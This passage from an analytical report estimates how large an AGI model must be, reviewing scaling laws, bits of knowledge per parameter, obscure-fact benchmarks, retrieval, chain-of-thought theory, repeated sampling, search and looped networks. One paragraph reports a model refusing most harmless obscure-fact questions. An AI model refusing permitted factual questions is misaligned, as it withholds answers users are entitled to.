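Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and P is a constant. For a given R, the penalty rises with N, but at a fixed training budget a larger model makes fewer passes. Substituting C = 6NU(1 + R) gives a penalty of P × (C/(6U²) − N/U), which falls as N rises, so this penalty is not a reason to use a smaller model when data is scarce.

In one test, the researchers had 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The original Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data, while their most complete scaling law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. They trained both models, and the larger one's loss was about 0.14 lower.

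Two other papers complicate this advice. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which used only 200 million tokens, larger models hardly helped under standard training. With strong regularisation, which discourages memorising, they did help, but with diminishing returns. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises Lovelace and colleagues' recommendations for keeping the same training settings at every model size. All the models in these studies are hundreds of times smaller than the ones this report considers. If the pattern holds at that scale, a shortage of text would be a reason to build larger models than the 20-to-1 rule suggests.

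### From loss to general intelligence

Scaling laws predict a model's loss on text, and none of them gives the loss at which a model becomes an AGI. People who agree about the curves can therefore disagree completely about how much reducing the loss by the last few hundredths matters.

Gwern thinks the last small reductions in loss are worth the most. A model learns common things first, such as spelling and which words go together, and these account for most of the fall in loss. What remains is rare and difficult. Any reader would notice if a model guessed at random between "he" and "she", but by Gwern's estimate, always getting the pronoun right lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead changes it far less. People predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, by the figure Gwern uses, and the models of the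 time were more than 0.4 bits worse. Gwern thought this gap contained nearly everything the models lacked, including common sense and an understanding of other people's plans. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) makes the related point that the average gives every token equal weight, although some tokens matter much more than others for a given ability.

This explains how a small fall in loss could bring a large new ability, but it doesn't show that the next fall will. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that knowing a perfect predictor would be intelligent is not enough without some idea of when a model gets close enough. It says the enthusiasts' main evidence was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. Gwern conceded the point in his essay, writing "I don't know" about what a further 30% fall in loss would bring, and he knew of nobody who did.

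Human performance at next-token prediction doesn't supply a threshold for AGI either. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and sceptic, the sceptic says that models already predict the next token better than people do. If so, a model can pass the human level on this measure without being an AGI.

The sceptic also cites an extrapolation that training a model to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP. By the √(C/120) rule, that model would have about 29,000 trillion parameters. The extrapolation was for paper-length text that nobody could tell from a human's. It was far too pessimistic as a forecast of ability, since models trained with many orders of magnitude less compute now do useful research. Those models also had reinforcement learning and test-time computation, which the extrapolation left out.

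Lower loss does not always bring better scores on particular tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse or showed no trend. Measuring loss on different text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

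*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a much more consistent relationship, with models of every size and training method falling on a single curve of benchmark performance against loss. The two studies probably differ partly because they plotted different things. The accuracy curve is an average over five benchmarks, which smooths out irregularities in any one of them. For harder tests such as mathematics problems, where small models score close to zero, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of whether it produced one. The training data also matters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss reliably indicates ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

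Within one developer's series of models, lower loss should generally mean a more capable model, but a particular ability may appear early, late or all at once. OpenAI's published loss figures show no plateau so far, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that they still track perceived performance well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also find that more pretraining computation continues to improve capabilities. They say progress up to 2030 is hard to predict and could plausibly slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate.

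The √(C/120) rule gives the best model size for a given amount of computation, not a minimum size for AGI. A model half as large can reach the same loss with about 1.4 times the computation. The formula for loss might give a minimum. If AGI required some particular loss, a model whose size term exceeded the gap between that loss and the floor could never reach it, however much text it trained on. With the refitted constants, a loss 0.1 above the floor would need at least 39 billion parameters, and a loss 0.01 above it would need at least 29 trillion.

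But nobody knows the threshold, and estimates of the loss floor from the Chinchilla runs alone range from 1.69 to 1.91, a spread more than twice the gap between the two thresholds. The constants also come from one network design trained on one collection of text, and a better design or better data would change them.

Even if a threshold were known, it would apply only to models that answer without reasoning first, using one pass through the network per token, as a base model does when it predicts text. Some newer scaling laws also include the number of samples a model draws at test time. Under these laws, a smaller model with a higher loss can make up some of the difference by drawing more samples.

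## Facts that must be stored in parameters

More samples and longer reasoning help when a model already has what it needs to work out an answer, but they can't supply an arbitrary fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example that USTC Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, started in 2014. A model that never stored this date can't deduce it by reasoning longer.

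A model without tools can draw only on its parameters, the text in its context and the randomness in how it picks tokens. A longer chain of thought can recombine what is in the parameters and the text, but it adds no new information about the outside world. If a founding year could be anything from 1500 to 2025, identifying it takes about 9 bits, since 2^9 is 512. Making many attempts doesn't supply those bits. A model that tries every year will produce the right one, but picking it out requires already having that information. Proofs are different, because a proof checker can verify a correct proof without having it stored.

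Few facts are completely arbitrary. For example, a country's capital is probably one of its larger cities, which narrows the choice. The model must store in its parameters whatever information about a fact it can't infer from such regularities.

### How much a parameter can hold

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people to measure how much factual information models can store. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so they knew how many bits the facts contained. They trained models of many sizes on the biographies and calculated, from each model's accuracy, the fewest bits it must have stored. The models reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

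Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorising some of it. The researchers counted the memorised bits as 704 minus the bits needed to encode the string with the model's help. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more strings until the total memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

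The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for instance, reports about 0.8 for small models memorising random labels. These figures describe what training achieved, so a better method might store more. Precision sets a firmer limit than anything in the scaling laws. A parameter kept in 8 bits can't hold more than 8 bits of information, so at that precision no method can improve on 2 bits per parameter by more than a factor of four.

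*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a bound which predicts that, when a model has more facts to learn than its fixed memory can hold, adding independent facts lets it cover more questions but makes it less accurate on each fact.

### From a number of facts to a number of parameters

Suppose an AGI had to know one of Allen-Zhu and Li's short biographies for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Their lists allow 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Multiplied together, these give about 2.1 × 10^14 possible biographies, so each one takes log2(2.1 × 10^14) ≈ 47.6 bits. (The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but that follows from the employer and takes no extra room.) Eight billion of them take 3.8 × 10^11 bits, and dividing by the bits per parameter gives the minimum size:

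| Bits per parameter | Where the rate comes from | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ceiling for 8-bit parameters | 48 billion |
| 3.6 | Random strings | 106 billion |
| 2 | Each fact met 1,000 times | 190 billion |
| 1 | Each fact met 100 times | 380 billion |
| 0.05 | Each fact met 100 times, among junk text | 7.6 trillion |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens into the training text for every useful one. This cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. When they put a marker in front of the useful text, like the site name that comes with a web page, the reduction was only a factor of 2, because the models learned which text to prioritise. The quality of the training data can therefore determine whether a model needs hundreds of billions of parameters or trillions, if results from these small models hold for large ones.

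Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge an AGI would need to store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Their estimate assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which seems low. Li cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. An AGI that had to memorise all of Wikidata would therefore be roughly as large as the size hypothesis predicts, but few definitions of AGI require anything like that.

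### Testing real models on obscure facts

In a paper posted in April 2026 and later revised, Li tests how much real models know, using a benchmark of 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easy questions cover facts such as the capital of Portugal. Harder ones cover facts such as when National Pingtung University of Education was founded, or a little-known computer scientist's field and one of their papers. Li took most of the hard questions from Wikidata and databases of research papers, and left out any that a model could answer by applying a rule.

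He assigned the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing ability. Each question went into the tier of the weakest landmark that could answer it, or into tier 7 if none could. He then ran the questions on 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged in size from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Tier | Weakest landmark that could answer | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
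|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

Overall, a model with ten times the parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). Li discarded questions that a smaller landmark model got right but a larger one got wrong, which probably makes the fit tighter than it would be for facts in general. But on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark he did not build, size accounted for 90% of the variation among the ten models with published scores.

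For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reproduced the first version of the work, think the gap is partly an artefact of the narrow range of active parameter counts in these models. They still found that a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters stores about as much knowledge as a dense model of that size. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models. The inactive parameters in a mixture of experts, which add little compute, therefore store knowledge too.

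Li also tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on obscure facts at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The "densing law", a claim that the size needed for a given ability halves every few months, would predict 1.3. By contrast, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis of obscure facts in several ways and never found a meaningful trend. This is good evidence that developers have learned to fit much more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but not more obscure facts.

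A small model could in principle pass the test. At 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions take up less than 13,000 bits, which would fit in a few thousand parameters. The score measures model size only because the questions are a sample of everything a model might have learned from similar training text. A developer who chose that text differently could break the link between score and size. One commenter on *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence's write-up, expects this to happen because training on very obscure facts has little commercial value.

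Li's main purpose was to estimate the parameter counts of closed models from their scores, using the fitted line. The error band is about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters corresponds to a range of about 300 billion to 3 trillion. Very few of the models used to fit the line have more than 1 trillion parameters.

Refusals are another problem, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that hasn't stored the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. On Li's line, that would make the newer model less than a twentieth the size of the older one. But it refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older model refused only 15%, so the gap in scores probably comes more from refusals than from size.

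The estimates in the first version were much less reliable than they looked. Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and changed the scoring in his revision.

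### What extra thinking adds

If stored facts are the limit, thinking for longer should barely change a model's score. Li compared 30 models with thinking mode on and off, and found that thinking raised the score by 2.3 points on average, about as much as 40% more parameters would. The gain was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points, which Li attributes mainly to extra refusals, to a gain of 17 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

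The other test uses OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer. Three of the four scored only about 1 point higher than their standard versions, and the fourth, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 5.5 points higher.

A gain of 17 points is hard to dismiss, since Li's line would predict it for a model 12 times larger. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues help explain how thinking can improve factual answers. They asked three models simple factual questions with reasoning on and off, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many.

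Part of the benefit came from computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26%, compared with 21% without reasoning. More repetition raised accuracy on that set up to about 2,000 tokens, then lowered it. The rest came mostly from the model recalling related facts, which led it to the right answer. When the researchers extracted those facts and gave them to the model with reasoning turned off, they recovered most of the gain. However, a model that made up a fact while reasoning was more likely to give a wrong final answer.

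A model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. Thinking recovers some of these facts, but it can't recover facts the model never stored. The weaker models in the study gained the most, presumably because they had more knowledge they couldn't recall without thinking.

### Looking things up instead

An AGI could also avoid memorising most facts by looking them up. Sam Altman's ideal of a tiny reasoning model depends on this. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes him as saying "Using these models as databases is sort of ridiculous", because they are slow, expensive and unreliable at it. He is amazed that they can reason. He added that OpenAI was not about to ship his ideal model, though he thought things were heading that way.

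Andrej Karpathy goes further and considers memory a handicap. In his interview with Patel, he said that people memorise poorly and so have to look for general patterns, while language models are distracted by everything they remember. He wants to "delete the memory" and keep what he calls the algorithms for thought. In a June 2025 post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he described the cognitive core as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

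Karpathy says today's models are so large because a typical document in a pretraining dataset is garbage, and compressing it all is mostly "memory work instead of cognitive work". Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text gives this some support. But Karpathy gave little reason for his figure of a billion parameters. When Patel suggested the core might be far smaller, Karpathy replied that it should surely take at least a billion "knobs" to do something interesting.

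Some evidence suggests that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters performs about as well as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The paper hypothesizes that this kind of reasoning compresses into few parameters, while broad knowledge still depends on scale.

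Retrieval (searching an outside source and putting the results into the model's context) is well suited to the facts on Li's test. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) explains that knowledge in parameters is quick to use and easy to recombine, but imprecise, fixed after training and hard to correct. Retrieval makes up for these weaknesses. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that models may also use information in their context more flexibly than information they learned in training. There seems to be little reason to store a founding year or an employer's address in parameters at all.

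But the model has to find the right text first. It can't read everything, even with Altman's trillion tokens of context. A small model with a width of 2,000 would need about 40 million times its usual computation per token to attend to that much text, by the earlier attention formula. It would have to search and read only a small part, and searching well requires knowledge of what to look for.

A model can easily look up a founding year, because the question identifies the missing fact. Searching is harder when nothing in the task points to what is missing. Suppose an engineer asks a model to check the design of a steel tank for use in the Arctic. Some steels become brittle in the cold. A model with this fact stored in its parameters will look up the figures for the steel in question, but a model without it may never search for them.

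The second model could make up for this by searching more widely, for example by looking up common reasons why tanks fail in cold places. Longer computation can therefore replace some stored knowledge, but only if the model has tools. This will probably work worst in research, where the useful fact may come from a field that nobody has connected to the problem.

Knowing that a fact might matter also takes much less storage than knowing its details. If each cue that a fact might matter took 100 bits, 50 billion parameters could hold a billion cues at 2 bits per parameter. The 100 bits is an assumption, and nobody has measured how many cues an AGI would need. Still, the need to notice relevant facts seems a better argument against a core of 1 billion parameters than against one of 100 billion. Karpathy himself wants the core to keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that has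 to look up everything "can't think in your head".

Karpathy also expected large models to come first. In a July 2024 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". In his view, large models would rewrite the data into a form that teaches small models to think without storing all the facts. If he is right, that is another reason to expect the first AGI to be larger than the smallest possible one.

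## How test-time computation can stand in for size

A small model that looks up its facts still has to work out what follows from them. It can spend extra computation on this in four main ways: writing a longer chain of thought, making many separate attempts, searching through partial solutions, or passing repeatedly through the same layers of the network. These methods make up for different weaknesses and fail under different conditions.

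### Chains of thought and serial reasoning

A chain of thought lets each pass through the network build on the steps already written. This helps most with serial problems, where each step depends on the result of the one before.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Large ones have from a few dozen layers to a little over 100. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that needs another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it produces a token. Developers put most extra parameters into wider layers or more experts, which doesn't raise this limit.

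Suppose a model gets a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups, such as "swap the second and fourth", and has to give the final order. This is easy for anyone who writes down the order after each instruction. But probably no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can do it in a single pass for lists of every length.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Logic circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers. The cup problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, which contains all of TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger,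 but nobody has proved it.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth that answers these problems directly needs a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out its working, five layers of fixed width are enough for expressions of any length, and four are enough for the equations. The network reads its own output back as input, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the working. The researchers also trained models on these tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models that learned from worked solutions solved the problems consistently and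 did well on longer problems than they had trained on.

How much a chain adds depends on its length. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal found that:

- About log n steps add very little.
- About n steps are enough to follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups, which have 120 possible orders.
- A number of steps polynomial in n is enough for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and for nothing beyond that.

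In the proof, the model imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and the state it entered in one step, so a computation of t steps takes t tokens. To read the tape, the model uses attention to find the latest token that records a write to the current position.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar result for circuits. A transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. The researchers also trained models on serial tasks, such as combining rearrangements and squaring a number repeatedly. Shallow models succeeded when they wrote out steps, but without the steps, models needed many layers or failed.

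These theorems rest on simplifications. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow slowly with the length of the text, idealise how attention weighs tokens, and slightly alter how a transformer rescales numbers between layers. Li and colleagues keep the precision constant but let the width grow slowly. The limits on a single pass also concern inputs that grow without end, so they do not give the length at which a 100-layer model fails. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Qian Li and Wang, 2025) cites a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that following something like the cups in one pass takes a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so a deep model could in principle handle quite long lists. The proofs also show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

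In practice, models fall well short of what the theory allows in one pass. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them. Addition is in TC0, so a single pass could in principle be enough. But without reasoning first, neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion, could reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100, despite being smaller than Kimi K2.

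### How small a reasoning model could be in principle

Li and Wang proved that a single transformer with a fixed size in bits can carry out any computation if its context window is long enough. The window works like a queue. The model repeatedly reads the oldest token and writes an updated copy at the end, cycling through its entire memory. The window has to grow with the memory the computation needs, but not with its running time. The transformer runs more slowly than the original computation because simulating a single step can take a full pass through the queue.

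Real models have a fixed window, which eventually fills up. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that what happens then matters more for the system's computational power than the transformer itself:

- If the system replaces older text with a summary, as several coding agents do, its memory never exceeds a fixed amount. It cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same.
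- If the system keeps all the text in a queue and shows the model a sliding window, it has memory in proportion to the input. A model that sees only two tokens at a time is then enough.
- If the model can read from and write to an unlimited external memory, the system can in principle compute anything.

Given enough steps and an external memory, a system that can run Python programs can carry out any possible computation, no matter which transformer it contains. Computability alone therefore sets almost no minimum size for an AGI that has those resources.

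Li and Wang point out that a tiny transformer could run Levin's universal search, which tries all possible programs and gives shorter ones more time. This search solves any problem with checkable solutions as fast as the best algorithm, up to a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each bit in the length of the best program. For a program of 1,000 bits, equivalent to 125 characters of text, the factor is about 10^301, which makes the search impractical. A trained model avoids such a search because its parameters already hold useful methods. Any real minimum size must come from how much a model has to store, what training can teach a small network, or how reliably the network carries out each step.

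### Errors in long chains

Reliability matters because errors compound. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. Sinha and colleagues solve for the longest task a model can complete with success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
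|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's reliability at each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it allows tasks ten times as long. If larger models are even slightly more reliable at each step, they could be much better at long tasks, which is an argument for size that doesn't depend on how much they know.

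Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though at most four sizes were tested in each family.

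The models also became less accurate per step as they went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Greater size largely solved the problem of long texts, since models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but even these models got worse when it did.

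Thinking did solve it for Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have helped them start afresh each turn. Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The developers have not published the sizes of these 2025 models, so the differences could come from size, training or both.

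The formula also assumes that a model never notices its mistakes. If a check catches nine errors out of ten, steps that are 99.9% reliable work as well as steps that are 99.99% reliable, and success over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Doing every step three times and taking the majority answer would raise it to 99.7%, because a step would fail only if at least two of the three attempts went wrong, which happens about three times in a million. By this calculation, tripling the computation could replace a roughly 300-fold cut in the error rate per step.

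Majority voting depends on errors being independent, but a model that misreads something once is likely to misread it again. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote at each turn helped Gemma3 12B only slightly. A chain of thought with the same number of tokens helped far more, and so did using a larger model. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context sooner, while Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck.

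An outside tool does not share the model's blind spots. A calculator would make this task trivial, and running a program's tests can reveal errors that the model would miss however often it reread the code. Long chains should therefore work best for small models when feedback from the world or a tool regularly corrects their errors, and they are riskier when the model can rely only on its own judgement.

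### Many attempts

A model can also make k separate attempts at the same problem. Random choices of tokens make the attempts differ, and a vote or a verifier then picks one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts include a correct one 63% of the time, and 459 attempts include one 99% of the time. In general, if the chance of success on each attempt is p, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes about 4.6/p attempts, so a model that succeeds once in a million tries needs about 4.6 million. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

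An average success rate can hide problems that a model has no chance of solving. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in one half of a benchmark and no chance on the other half. Its average is 1%. If it had a 1% chance on every problem, 100 attempts per problem would be expected to solve 63% of the benchmark. Here they would solve only 43%, and no number of attempts would solve more than half.

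The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but that attempt still has to be identified. Voting picks the most common answer, so if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong choice more certain. A right answer that turns up once in 100 attempts will normally lose. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, which is common with numbers but very rare with essays or engineering designs.

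A proof checker can pick out a single correct proof among millions of attempts. A verifier that makes mistakes is much less useful when correct attempts are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about one wrong attempt for every right one, so a choice among the accepted attempts is right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes. For that choice to be right 91% of the time, the verifier would have to accept only 0.1% of wrong attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore replace a great deal of size in formal mathematics, and in programming if the tests are thorough. They can replace much less in work such as choosing a business strategy, where nobody can easily check the answer, and an AGI would have to do that kind of work too.

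### Guided search

Checking partial solutions can avoid most of the wasted computation. Suppose a solution has 10 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average, so finding a solution takes about 10,000 steps. If a perfect verifier checks each step before the model goes on, each step takes two tries on average, for a total of 20 steps.

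*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms of search. In beam search, the model extends several partial solutions at once, a verifier scores the steps, and the system keeps only the best few for the next round. In lookahead search, the model writes a short continuation from each possible next step, and the verifier scores these continuations. The system takes the step with the best continuation and repeats the process.

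For each problem, their own system let a model choose between these methods and independent full attempts, ran ten times, and kept the solution whose steps had the highest average score. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 43.8% to 65.4% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 71.2% to 81.4%. On the 30 harder problems of the 2024 AIME contest, Llama went from one correct answer to three and Qwen from two to four.

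The gains were also weaker on the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, which Bilal and colleagues attribute to a less reliable verifier. This limitation matters for the strong test-time claim because a small model most needs help on hard problems. Search can also discard a good solution that starts strangely, or follow valid steps that don't lead to a solution. The verifier judged only whether each step followed correctly from the last, not whether the overall approach was promising.

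Frontier systems combine several of these methods. In its mid-2025 article *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, lists long chains of reasoning, recombining and grading reasoning steps, and voting among parallel attempts. Accuracy rose as developers combined more of these methods, but efficiency fell sharply. On ARC-AGI-1, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $200 per task. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 60.8% on its high setting, at $0.50 per task.

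### Passing through the same layers again

A model can also compute for longer without writing extra text. A looped or recurrent-depth network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. Cotra's genome anchor assumes only 750 million parameters but a lot of computation per parameter, so it would need a design that reuses parameters in a way like this.

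Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It works in three stages:

1. Two layers convert the text into an internal representation.
2. A block of four layers processes a random starting state together with this representation. The block then runs again on its own output, and receives the original representation afresh each time.
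3. After the chosen number of repetitions, two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

Repeating the block 32 times gives the eight-layer model an effective depth of 132 layers. The block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so each token then takes about as much computation as it would in a dense model with 50 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that the model would work with few or many.

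On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved none with one repetition and 42% with 32, under lenient marking. On an easier test of choosing a plausible continuation, it was close to its best with 8 repetitions. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without repetition. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10% of the GSM8K problems and the other version solved 2%, though the looped model used more computation.

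*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarises comparisons that hold training computation equal. In these, looped models have a higher loss and know fewer facts than ordinary ones, but match or beat them on reasoning. We would expect this if storing facts takes parameters and reasoning mainly takes serial steps. Geiping and colleagues also saw a hint of this pattern. On a science test, supplying a relevant fact with each question roughly halved their model's gap to OLMo-2, a better-trained ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. But several other ordinary models gained just as much, so the test is weak evidence that looping was responsible.

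Unlike a written chain of reasoning, looping does not fill the context, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes. It also needs no examples of written reasoning for training. But it still takes time, because each repetition must finish before the next can start. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software also stores a separate set of attention data for each repetition, so memory use can grow with the number of loops even though the number of parameters does not. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite the older data with little harm to its conversational ability, which would limit this growth in memory use.

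The largest looped language models in these studies have only about 3 billion parameters, and *Parcae* (2026), which found predictable scaling laws for looping, warns that its results come from small models. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fitted a law in which each repetition adds less than the one before and the total gain approaches a finite limit. Looped models matched ordinary ones that had twice as many total parameters. If that ratio held at large scale, looping could cut a requirement of 2 trillion parameters to 1 trillion, which is still far more than the 1 billion in Karpathy's core.

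## How much size extra computation replaces, as measured

Looped models were found to match models twice their size. Search, repeated attempts and longer chains of thought have sometimes made up for much larger differences in size. However, most studies measure savings in training computation rather than in parameters.

By the 6ND rule, training computation depends on both the active parameters and the amount of training text. What a tenfold cut means for size depends on what happens to the text:

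- If the smaller model trains on the same text as the larger one, it has a tenth of the parameters.
- If the text shrinks along with the parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, each falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. By this rule, 10^24 FLOP suits a dense model with 91 billion parameters, and 10^25 FLOP suits one with 290 billion. (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives 280 billion for the larger budget.)
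- If the developer cuts only the text, the model stays the same size.

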